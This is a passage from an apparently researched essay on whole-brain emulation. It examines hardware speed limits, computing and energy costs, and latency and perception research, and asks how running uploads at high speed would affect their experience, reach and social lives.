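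The comparison is accurate, but it covers only one part of a computer and one part of a brain. The speed of a whole emulation depends on how much computation each emulated moment requires and how much of it the computer can do in parallel.

### What a computer does in a tenth of a millisecond

Most large simulations of brain tissue advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds of emulated time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four jobs. First, each processor updates its own neurons and notes which have fired. Second, it gathers these firings, or spikes, into a list. Third, it sends the list to the processors that hold the receiving neurons. Fourth, those processors look up each connection in memory and add its strength to the input of the right neuron. A processor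 can't safely move on until the spikes it needs have arrived.

At k = 1,000, a step has to finish in 100 nanoseconds, or 300 ticks of a 3-gigahertz clock. Fetching a single number from a computer's main memory takes roughly that long. At k = 1,000,000, a step lasts about a third of a tick. So even a computer that finished every step in one tick would fall short of a million:

highest k = emulated time per step ÷ wall-clock time per tick = 0.0001 ÷ (1 ÷ 3,000,000,000) = 300,000

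Longer steps would raise this ceiling, but would make the model less accurate.

Distance also limits speed. At k = 1,000, each step lasts 100 nanoseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and signals in cables are slower, so a spike couldn't cross a large supercomputer hall within one step. Engineers could partly avoid this problem by putting neighbouring neurons on neighbouring chips, so that long cables carry only signals between distant parts of the brain. Those signals take several milliseconds in a living brain, so they could take many steps in the emulation.

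Using more processors helps only up to a point. Let W be the processor time that one step requires, P the number of processors that share it, and C the time that goes on communication and on anything else the processors can't share out. If each step covers d seconds of emulated time, then

k = d ÷ (W/P + C)

Adding processors raises P, which shrinks W/P but doesn't change C, so k can't exceed d/C. If d is 0.1 milliseconds and C is one microsecond, the emulation can't run more than 100 times faster than a brain, however many processors it uses. In practice, C often grows as the machine gets bigger.

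The argument for a millionfold speed-up works better for a machine that, like a brain, has a separate circuit for every neuron and synapse. Such a machine wouldn't have to simulate its neurons in turn or fetch their connections from a distant memory. If it were also the size of a brain, electrical signals could cross it fast enough for that speed-up.

A very fast emulation would be hard to cool. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, a machine of the same size that used the same energy per spike would give off 20 megawatts, and its power density would be more than a hundred times that of a typical nuclear reactor core. Spreading the machine out would make it easier to cool but would lengthen its wires. At k = 1,000, it would give off 20 kilowatts, which would be far more manageable.

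### Counting the operations

Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations (simple arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 of these operations per second. The range is so wide because nobody yet knows how much biological detail an emulation needs.

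*Brain performance in FLOPS* (AI Impacts, 2015) picks out the three levels of detail that the workshop's participants thought most plausible, which need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. It also gives the roadmap's estimates of the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level. These were 2019, 2033 and 2044 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers.

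In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report with Zanichelli, estimates that a human brain made of fairly simple model neurons would need about 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That is about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems. Even this newer estimate is uncertain. For a mouse brain, the 2025 report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 operations per second), while Schons's essay gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

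A 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the funder now known as Coefficient Giving gives a much lower figure for the human brain, 10^15. He estimated the computing needed to match the brain's performance at tasks, which might be far less than what is needed to reproduce a particular brain.

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain run from 10^14 to 10^15. If there are 5 × 10^14, and the computer updates each one 10,000 times per emulated second with two operations per update, the emulation requires roughly 10^19 operations per emulated second.

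- At k = 1, the computer needs 5 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 2 = 10^19 operations per second.
- At k = 1,000, it has to do the same work in a thousandth of the time, so it needs 10^22.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, performs about 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second. Based only on the number of operations, the first emulation would need about six such machines and the second nearly 6,000.

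| What the model represents | Operations per second at k = 1 | At k = 1,000 | El Capitans needed at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons (2008 estimate) | 10^18 | 10^21 | about 600 |
| Simple neurons (Schons) | 10^19 | 10^22 | about 6,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron (2008) | 10^22 | 10^25 | about 6 million |
| Chemical concentrations as well (2008) | 10^25 | 10^28 | about 6 billion |

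Better software could greatly reduce the computation needed to emulate simple neurons. Most synapses do nothing in most steps, so a program could update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire twice a second on average, the synapses in the example need only 2 × 10^15 operations per second. A simple neuron takes up to 40 operations per emulated millisecond, which adds about 3 × 10^15 for 86 billion neurons. The total is around 5 × 10^15, about 2,000 times less than before. At k = 1,000 it is 5 × 10^18, or the capacity of three El Capitans. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect this method to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though by less if neurons fire often, and they warn that it is poorly suited to detailed neurons.

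Three supercomputers still couldn't run a brain at a thousand times its normal speed, because moving the data takes longer than doing the calculations. Peak computing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that multiplies computing power by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29. A recent GPU can hold 288 gigabytes and read about 8 terabytes a second, so reading its full memory once takes 36 milliseconds. An emulation that had to do this for every simulated 0.1-millisecond step would run 360 times slower than a brain.

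### How fast real simulations run

Neuroscientists commonly test the speed of brain simulations on a standard model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of sensory cortex. The model has 77,169 neurons and around 300 million synapses, according to Lindqvist and Podobas in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). Its neurons are about as simple as spiking neurons can be. Incoming spikes raise a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

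When the model first appeared, one emulated second took several minutes to compute. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how research groups then competed to run it faster. In 2018 ordinary processors reached k = 0.4. A year later Oliver Rhodes and colleagues reached k = 1, or real time, on SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons, by computing each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds (*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2019). When a burst of activity at the start overloaded one of its processors, that processor discarded the excess spikes to keep up.

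In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), Kurth, Senk and colleagues simulated a network of neurons faster than real time on a conventional computer. In 2023, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, ran 20 times faster than real time (k = 20). Such speeds help neuroscientists who study learning, because they need to follow brain activity over hours or days.

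Schöfmann and colleagues reported a record speed of 22.7 times real time in a 2026 paper. They used four chips that keep all their data in small, fast memories beside the processors. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because the added communication time outweighed the gain from more computing power. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time.

The speed record rose by a factor of thousands between 2014 and 2023, and by about a tenth in the next three years. This slowdown doesn't show that speeds have hit a limit, because few groups compete and the latest one wanted both high speed and hardware that could easily switch to other models. Modellers now hope for k = 100, but nobody has run even this small, simplified piece of cortex at close to k = 1,000.

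Some hardware does run that fast, but with much smaller networks. In BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, each model neuron is a physical circuit whose voltage rises, leaks and triggers a spike as a real neuron's does, only faster. The chips don't calculate the voltage step by step. Compared with biological neurons, BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster, and an earlier version ran about 10,000 times faster. These chips are the best evidence that k = 1,000 is physically achievable for something that resembles brain tissue.

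These chips achieve this speed by limiting the number of connections. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each. Neurons in the Potjans–Diesmann model have an average of 3,880 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the model would need more than 2,000 chips. By the same calculation, a brain with 5 × 10^14 synapses would need nearly four billion. The links between chips would also have to deliver spikes a thousand times faster than nerve fibres do to keep the emulation's timing correct.

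Simulations with many more neurons have all run slower than real time. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. They gave each neuron a branching shape and detailed electrical behaviour, and one simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute. A Japanese team had earlier simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, on the K supercomputer.

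Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China ran the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. At the slowest speed, five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to the cables between the GPUs, which left the chips waiting for one another's messages.

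| Simulation | Neurons | k | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One BrainScaleS-2 chip | 512 | about 1,000 | Most of the connections a real neuron has |
| Potjans–Diesmann model (2026 record) | 77,169 | 22.7 | Neuron shapes, learning, the rest of the brain |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | about 9 million | about 0.03 | Learning, the rest of the brain |
| Cerebellum on K | 68 billion | about 0.002 | Measured wiring, the rest of the brain |
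| Human-scale brain at Fudan | 86 billion | 0.008 to 0.015 | Measured wiring, most synapses, neuron shapes |

The table doesn't show that large brains have to run slowly, because a bigger model can use more processors, and in principle each processor can have the same amount of work as in a smaller model. But the bigger machine has to keep its parts synchronized over longer distances, which gets harder as k rises.

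### Fast simulations of nobody in particular

None of these runs reproduced an individual's brain. Potjans and Diesmann had average figures for how often each type of neuron connects to each other type, and the software draws the individual connections at random. Senk and colleagues report that the model still passed the standard accuracy tests when researchers gave every synapse between two groups of neurons the same average strength. So the benchmark can't show whether a simulation has kept the differences between individual synapses, where neuroscientists think most of a person's memories are stored. A program that leaves out these differences can also run faster, because it has much less data to fetch.

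The Fudan model came a little closer to copying a particular person, because the team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. But the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. The team also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, so that the model would fit on their machine.

Only very small brains have complete wiring maps. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of a fruit fly's brain from a map of about 140,000 neurons in one fly. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in living flies. A model this small is easy to run fast. In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran it on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which handle spikes as they occur, and it was orders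 of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware.

The model fly couldn't fly, court or learn, and most of its brain was inactive during the feeding test. A wiring map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, so the modellers had to assume this, and they used one simple equation for all the neurons. Although the model is based on one animal's wiring, it is still a simulation rather than an emulation.

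The main barrier to better brain emulations is a lack of experimental data, rather than limits in hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings capture about half of them for a few minutes.

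According to the summary, emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, are possible within the decade. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Schons's optimistic guess is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because they will have to combine data from many brains. Copying one person's memories and personality would be a further step.

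Learning will also make emulations harder to speed up. Zanichelli and colleagues based their computing estimates on two neuron models, neither of which includes long-lasting changes in synapses, so an upload running on either could never remember a new friend's name. Simulating those changes would require the computer to write new values to memory as well as read old ones. The fastest speeds on record therefore come from an easier problem than running an upload.

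### The price of a year

For the 2026 record, Schöfmann and colleagues measured an energy use of about 11,362 joules over 15 emulated minutes, or 12.6 joules per emulated second. A human brain has about 1.1 million times as many neurons as their model. If each neuron used the same amount of energy, a human-sized version would use 14 million joules per emulated second. Running it in real time (k = 1) would therefore take 14 megawatts, 700,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

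Over a year, that comes to about 123 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $12 million, while a brain's energy for the year would cost less than $20 at the same price. The estimate counts only the chips' power, and these neurons are very simple, so a faithful emulation on current hardware would cost more.

The machine could cost much more than its electricity. If each of Schons's 20,000 GPUs costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the hardware costs $160 million per calendar year, and it might not even reach k = 1.

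Running an emulation faster takes more power, but not necessarily more energy per emulated year. If power rises in proportion to k, the same emulation at k = 1,000 needs 14 gigawatts, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. It gets through 1,000 emulated years in a calendar year, and each one takes 123 gigawatt-hours, the same as at k = 1.

If the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, a fast upload pays as much for each year of experience as a slow one on the same hardware. More efficient hardware would make each year cheaper, but speed alone would not. Speed matters because it would let a rich upload spend its money on a thousand years of experience within one calendar year, which a human can't do however rich they are.

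The proportional price depends on Hanson's claim that double the speed takes about double the hardware. This is plausible while each processor handles many neurons in turn, because a second processor can take over half of them. The simple formula for k shows where it fails. If k_max stands for the limit d/C, and idle processors cost as much as busy ones, the price of an emulated year is

price = base price ÷ (1 − k/k_max)

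At a tenth of the maximum speed, a year costs about 11 per cent more than the base price. It costs twice the base price at half the maximum speed, and a hundred times the base price at 99 per cent. Hanson's claim can therefore hold at most speeds but fail at the highest ones.

Hanson's claim depends on how high k_max is. In the 2026 experiment, going from four chips to eight nearly tripled the chip time needed for each emulated second, so cost was no longer proportional to speed by about k = 23. Hanson is writing about future hardware, and a machine with a circuit for every synapse could have a much higher limit. His claim is a reasonable forecast about such machines, but no measurement yet supports it at k = 1,000.

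Running the same chips at a higher clock speed would not keep the price down either. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, and higher clock speeds generally need higher voltages. If voltage had to rise in proportion to clock speed, doubling the speed would take eight times the power. Each emulated year would take half as long to run, so it would use four times the energy.

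Chips could become far more efficient before they reached any known physical limit. Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Schöfmann and colleagues report about 1.3 × 10^-8 joules each time a spike reaches a synapse, more than four trillion times as much. If the brain delivers spikes at the same rate per neuron, it uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules for each delivery, still millions of times Landauer's limit. Delivering a spike surely involves erasing more than one bit, so the true gaps are smaller.

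At Landauer's limit, an emulation that needs 10^19 operations per second and erases 1,000 bits per operation (an invented but reasonable number) would use about 30 watts at human speed (k = 1) and 30 kilowatts at a thousand times human speed (k = 1,000). A thousandfold speed-up is therefore physically possible with modest power if simple neuron models are enough. If the emulation has to track chemical concentrations and needs 10^25 operations per second, it would use 30 megawatts at k = 1 and 30 gigawatts at k = 1,000.

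A computer could in principle use less energy than this by not erasing information. Reversible computers, which so far exist only as small prototypes, would keep enough information to run each step backwards. They would still lose some energy to friction-like effects, but they would lose less per operation the slower they ran. Doubling an upload's speed on such a machine would roughly double the energy used per emulated year, so an upload could get more emulated years from a fixed supply of energy by running more slowly.

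## Which delays speed removes and which it creates

Suppose engineers do build hardware that runs an upload at k = 1,000. To a human observer, the upload would seem to have no reaction time, because it would press a virtual button a fifth of a millisecond after a light came on, where a person would take about a fifth of a second. This is the best reason for thinking that uploads would live without lag, but it holds only by the observer's clock. The upload would experience exactly the same delay as it would have before the scan.

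### How late a person's experience runs

People experience events some time after they happen. The eye takes 30 to 60 milliseconds to start signalling, and the brain then needs time to work out what it is seeing. Its characteristic electrical response to a face peaks about 170 milliseconds after the face appears. Signals from the body also take time to travel. A touch signal moving at 50 metres per second takes about 30 milliseconds to get from the foot to the head. The fibres that carry aching pain conduct at only about one metre per second, so the ache of a stubbed toe comes a second or more after the bump.

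Acting on what you perceive takes longer still. In *Ageing, Digital Literacy, and Interaction Modality in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2026), 202 people used several methods to select things in a virtual world. Their average reaction time ranged from 0.34 seconds with eye movements to 0.71 seconds with a virtual finger. But reaction time made up less than 3 per cent of the total task time, so people who reacted instantly would have finished only slightly sooner.

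People don't notice most of these delays because the brain corrects for them. Some of the evidence comes from the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which a light flashes level with a moving object but the object appears to be ahead of the flash. Romi Nijhawan proposed in 1994 that the brain compensates for the delay by predicting how far the object will have moved.

David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski tested this in 2000 with a moving ring that, after the flash, either kept going, stopped or reversed. Everything up to the flash was the same, so if the brain were predicting the ring's position, people should have seen it ahead every time. They saw it ahead when it kept going, level with the flash when it stopped, and displaced the other way when it reversed. What they saw at the moment of the flash therefore depended on what happened over roughly the next 80 milliseconds. Eagleman and Sejnowski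 call this postdiction. The brain waits for a little more evidence before reaching a conclusion, which people then experience as if it had been there from the start.

Touch works in a similar way. In 1972 Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick reported that when someone gets a few quick taps on the wrist followed by a few near the elbow, the taps seem to hop up the arm, and some are felt where nothing touched the skin. The brain can't place a tap halfway up the arm until it has received the taps near the elbow, so it must locate the earlier taps afterwards.

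Researchers still disagree about how much of the flash-lag effect comes from prediction and how much from postdiction. Either way, nobody feels 80 milliseconds behind the world, and an upload that inherited these delays wouldn't notice them either.

### Why running faster leaves internal delays alone

Suppose a process in the brain model takes n steps, each standing for s seconds of brain activity, so the delay is d = n × s emulated seconds. If the model runs k times as fast as a biological brain, the computer works out each step in s/k seconds, and the whole process takes d/k seconds of real time. A clock in the upload's virtual room also runs k times as fast as a real one, so it advances by k × d/k = d seconds, and the upload waits d seconds whatever the value of k.

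A delay outside the emulation doesn't shrink in this way. If a signal spends t seconds of wall-clock time travelling to a distant city and back, the upload lives through k × t seconds before it returns. The total lag L, by the upload's clock, is therefore

L = d + k × t

If the outside delay t is zero, raising the speedup k doesn't change the delay L. Otherwise, L grows as k rises. At any speedup, L is at least as long as the internal delay d. The table uses an internal delay of 0.2 seconds and an outside delay of 0.1 seconds.

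| Speed factor | Total lag by the upload's clock | Total lag by the wall clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.1002 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 0.1000002 seconds |

Speed helps an upload deal with things that haven't sped up. A tennis ball served at 50 metres per second travels 10 metres in the fifth of a second a human takes to react, but only one centimetre before an upload at k = 1,000 reacts.

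Engineers could create this advantage inside a virtual world by running the brain model at k = 1,000 and the world at k = 500. The upload's reactions would then take half as much of the world's time. But everything in the world, such as a falling glass, would seem to move at half speed, and so would the upload's own limbs if they obeyed the world's physics. In *Upload/Download*, a mailing-list exchange, Resch (2024) quotes a 2012 essay by Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement. Henson expected that even a modest speed-up of the mind alone would make moving feel like "wading through molasses".

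### Editing the delays out

Engineers would have to change the model to shorten an internal delay as measured by the upload's own clock. The easiest delays to cut are those in the simulated body. The software could deliver a touch on the foot to the brain at once, and skip the delay in the eye, without altering any neurons in the brain.

But the brain has learned to expect those delays. In 2006, Chess Stetson and colleagues had people press a key that made a light flash. Once people were used to a delay of about 135 milliseconds, the researchers sometimes made the flash come sooner, and people often judged that it had come *before* they pressed the key. An upload whose delay suddenly fell by 50 milliseconds might briefly feel its hand move before it had decided to move it. Less lag therefore doesn't automatically feel more immediate, though the illusion should wear off as the brain adjusts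 to the new delay.

Delays between neurons are riskier to remove, because the brain uses timing to learn. At many synapses, the connection strengthens if a signal arrives a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives a few milliseconds after. Suppose a signal normally arrives 5 milliseconds after the neuron fires. If engineers cut the delay by 10 milliseconds, the signal arrives 5 milliseconds before the neuron fires, and the connection strengthens instead of weakening. The upload would start with the original brain's memories but would learn differently from then on.

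Faster wiring couldn't remove the 80-millisecond wait in Eagleman and Sejnowski's experiment, because the brain is waiting to see how the ring moves after the flash. A brain that settled on an answer at the flash would lack that evidence and would sometimes be wrong about where the ring went, so seeing accurately requires some delay.

### What lag does to people in virtual worlds

Delays outside the emulation would affect an upload much as a slow headset affects a human. Researchers have measured how much delay people can detect and how much they can tolerate, and the two amounts differ.

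People detect lag best when they can see something undelayed for comparison. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (2026) tested 30 people in augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real room, and in virtual reality, which replaces the view completely. In augmented reality they could detect a lag of 2.8 milliseconds on average, because a delayed virtual ball visibly slides against the real room when the head turns. In virtual reality the average was 33.6 milliseconds, excluding five people who couldn't reliably detect a lag of 60 milliseconds. An upload whose whole world came from one computer would be in the same position as the people in virtual reality, because it would have nothing undelayed to compare with.

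Lag impairs movement before it weakens the sense of controlling and owning a virtual body. Waltemate, Senna and colleagues, in *The Impact of Latency on Perceptual Judgments and Motor Performance*, had ten volunteers copy a moving figure while watching their own avatar in a virtual mirror. The avatar lagged 45 to 350 milliseconds behind them. Accuracy fell once the lag exceeded 75 milliseconds. The volunteers' feelings that they controlled the avatar and that its body was their own declined only above 125 milliseconds, and neither disappeared even at 350. The volunteers also seemed to infer the lag from their mistakes more than they perceived it directly.

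That last finding may explain a result that otherwise seems contradictory. *Task-Irrelevant delay fails to disrupt subjective feelings of Ownership, Agency, and Presence* (Altun, van Dam and colleagues, 2026) found that a delay that didn't matter to the task left people's sense of body, control and presence intact. If people judge lag by how badly things go, they may not notice a delay that causes no mistakes. But ten volunteers and a conference abstract are weak evidence for this, and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

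Lag also costs more on difficult tasks. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, asked eight people to move a mouse pointer to targets on a screen. Going from almost no lag to 225 milliseconds raised the average movement time from 911 to 1,493 milliseconds and the error rate from 3.6 to 11.3 per cent. They fitted the movement time, in milliseconds, with the formula

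movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty

Difficulty is log₂(A/W + 1), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target one centimetre wide and 15 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4. Reaching it takes 906 milliseconds without lag and 1,306 with a lag of 100 milliseconds. The increase is four times the lag, probably because people home in on a target through a series of corrections and have to wait for feedback on each one.

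People can work together despite longer delays, depending on the task. In *Latency Effects on Multi-Dimensional QoE in Networked VR Whiteboards* (2026), pairs of people shared a virtual whiteboard. With delays below 300 milliseconds, the session felt equally interactive whether partners took turns or worked side by side. Above that, turn-taking felt clearly worse.

### How far apart fast minds can be

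These thresholds set limits on distance, because no signal travels faster than light. If an upload can tolerate a round trip of b emulated seconds, the signal has b/k seconds of wall-clock time to go there and back. At the speed of light, c, the greatest distance is

D = c × b ÷ (2 × k)

For b = 0.1 seconds, this gives 15,000 kilometres at k = 1, 15 kilometres at k = 1,000 and 15 metres at k = 1,000,000. Hanson (2016) likewise says in *The Age of Em* that ems running at a thousand times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

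| Round trip by the upload's clock | Why it matters | Distance at k = 1,000 | Distance at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 milliseconds | The average person just detects headset lag | 5 km | 5 m |
| 75 milliseconds | Movements become less accurate | 11 km | 11 m |
| 125 milliseconds | An avatar starts to feel less like one's own body | 19 km | 19 m |
| 300 milliseconds | Taking turns at shared work gets harder | 45 km | 45 m |
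| 2 seconds | Henson's limit for a telephone-like conversation | 300 km | 300 m |

The real distances would be shorter, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in empty space and the computers at each end need time to work. To keep the lag undetectable to an upload at k = 1,000, the computer must receive a turn of the head, work out the new view and send it back within about 34 millionths of a second. The virtual world therefore has to run on hardware close to the upload's brain, and at the same speed. If the world updated its pictures only 50 times per wall-clock second, the upload would experience a 20-second wait for each new one.

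An upload could still visit a virtual place that ran on distant hardware. Hanson points out that it would react late to events around it, because its brain would be running somewhere else. It could instead move its brain model to a computer near that hardware, which would take time but would have to happen only once per visit.

At k = 1,000,000, light would seem to travel about as fast as a jetliner, as Resch remarks. A round trip to the other side of the Earth would take a day and a half by the upload's clock, and one to the Moon about a month. A message to a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit would bring a reply after 63 years. (Henson's figure of 2,169 years for this is a miscalculation.)

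Fast uploads would therefore form local groups, but the groups needn't be small. Henson imagines a hollow sphere on the sea floor, 300 metres across, with minds packed one layer deep on its surface. If each mind's hardware fills a ten-centimetre cube, the sphere holds 28 million people who can all talk at a million times human speed. It uses more than 500 gigawatts, even though he assumes hardware a thousand times more efficient than a brain. Each tenfold increase in speed requires a sphere a tenth as wide, which has room for a hundredth as many people, or 280,000 at k = 10,000,000. The limit on distance would cut uploads off from particular people and places, but it needn't make them lonely, because 280,000 is still far more people than anyone could get to know.

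Running slowly has the opposite effect. Radio signals take up to about 44 minutes to reach Mars and return. A retired upload running at k = 0.001 would experience that as under three seconds, so it could chat with a friend on Mars almost as people do on a bad phone line.

### Bodies that can keep up

A fast upload that wanted to handle physical objects would need an unusual body. In a human-sized robot that moved at ordinary human speed, an arm movement that takes half a second would last more than eight minutes by the upload's clock at k = 1,000. Moving the arm a thousand times faster wouldn't be practical, because a hand that normally swings at two metres per second would have to swing at two kilometres per second, faster than a rifle bullet, and the forces on the arm would be a million times greater.

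Hanson's solution is to give faster minds smaller bodies. A limb half as long as another of the same shape and material naturally swings and vibrates about twice as fast. A body that feels natural to a mind running k times as fast as a human's would therefore be about 1/k of human height, which is a millimetre or two when k is 1,000.

How much a nerve delay matters depends on how fast the body moves. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, nerve signals travel at about 70 metres per second in elephants and 42 in shrews, but an elephant's limb is 100 times as long. A signal therefore takes about 60 times as long to travel along an elephant's leg as along a shrew's. The elephant can cope because its legs also swing more slowly.

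Life in a tiny body would still be strange. To an upload running a thousand times as fast in a body a thousand times smaller, gravity would seem a thousand times weaker. Timed by a clock that runs k times as fast, a falling object's acceleration is k² times smaller. But the upload's body is also k times smaller, so each metre seems k times as long, and gravity seems weaker by a factor of k. A human who topples over hits the ground in roughly half a second, while a body 1.7 millimetres tall would take about 19 seconds of emulated time to fall its own height. Hanson adds that winds would seem stronger. Crossing a one-metre table would be like walking a kilometre.

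The brain's hardware wouldn't fit inside such a body, so the upload would have to control it remotely and stay close to it to keep the delay short. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) reports that people steering an underwater vehicle kept closer to the right path with vibrations that signalled their position than with visual displays, as long as the delay was 0.2 seconds or less. The vibrations no longer helped at half a second, and at one second people strayed by about 30 centimetres whichever interface they used. An upload at k = 1,000 would experience a one-second delay with a body 150 kilometres away.

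### Friends at different speeds

Humans will seem slow to a fast upload wherever its hardware is located. If someone pauses for a second before replying, an upload at k = 1,000 waits about 17 minutes by its own clock. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about one word every seven minutes, and a five-minute call lasts about three and a half days.

The upload could have its computer record the call, do other things in the meantime, and then play the recording at a natural speed. The conversation would then be like an exchange of letters. If the human replied the next day, 2.7 years would have passed for the upload. Henson notes that this is nearly as long as Magellan's crew were out of touch on their voyage around the world.

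The upload could also slow down to k = 1 to visit its mother. An hour together would then feel like an hour to both of them, but the upload's fast friends would live through 42 days without it. If it visited her for one hour every week and otherwise ran at k = 1,000, about 19 years of its life would pass between visits. Resch makes a similar point about an upload that borrows a robot body to run around in the rain. If its friends ran at k = 1,000,000, it would miss years with them during a few minutes outside, and it could have had the same experience in a virtual world at their speed.

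Two uploads have an easier option, since the slower one can move to faster hardware for the conversation. If the cost of running an upload is proportional to its speed, an hour of conversation, as the slower upload experiences it, costs about the same at either speed. Even so, uploads who meet often would find it convenient to run at the same speed. Hanson expects uploads to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and cities to divide into regions for different speeds. He also expects faster uploads to have higher status, so that the clusters become social classes.

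Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks the gap between ems and humans would become dangerous. He argues that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, and that even a small risk of conflict per em generation would add up to a very high risk per human generation. With an invented risk of 0.1 per cent per em generation and a speed of k = 1,000, the chance of conflict within one human generation would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent.

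The calculation assumes that each em generation adds the same risk. But a generation of 25 years would pass in about nine days of human time, and humans can do little in nine days to provoke the ems. If conflict requires both sides to act, the risk per em generation would be much smaller than it is between human groups. Caplan's point about separate identities is harder to answer, because after nine days most adult ems might never have known a human.

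An upload that wanted to stay close to its mother could run at k = 1 for as long as she lived. If she lived another twenty years, it would share all of them with her, while friends who uploaded with it and chose k = 1,000 would live through 20,000 years.

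## How much more a mind could experience at once

Speeding up an upload, along with its friends and virtual world, would not by itself let it see more of a room at a glance than it did as a human. Whether engineers could change that depends on what limits experience. Someone watching a busy street receives about a billion bits per second through her eyes and acts on roughly ten. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. How much she experiences is a separate quantity, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

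### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The figures come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which compares the data our senses gather with the information our behaviour carries. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second (a million fibres × 50 spikes per second × 2 bits per spike), so the retina condenses the signal more than tenfold.

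For behaviour, Zheng and Meister begin with an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader can usually guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard a typist presses the keys doesn't count as information, since it doesn't change the text. She slows down sharply if she has to type random letters, which are harder to predict and so carry more information each.

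Slow fingers don't explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second, and solved it in about seven more. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he would have spent far longer moving than looking. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which is 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits per second, and still knew it five minutes later.

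Other tasks give rates from about 5 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to as many as 50, for recognising objects in half a second. Ten is a rough middle value, and using 50 instead would hardly change the contrast with a billion.

The figure leaves out most of what a body does without deliberation. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes like walking could reveal much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Paradromics, a brain implant company, calculates that even a crude description of someone's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each (3.3 bits), updated ten times a second. This estimate is too high because it treats every joint as free to jump to any position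 each tenth of a second. Paradromics also has a commercial interest in the question because it sells high-capacity implants.

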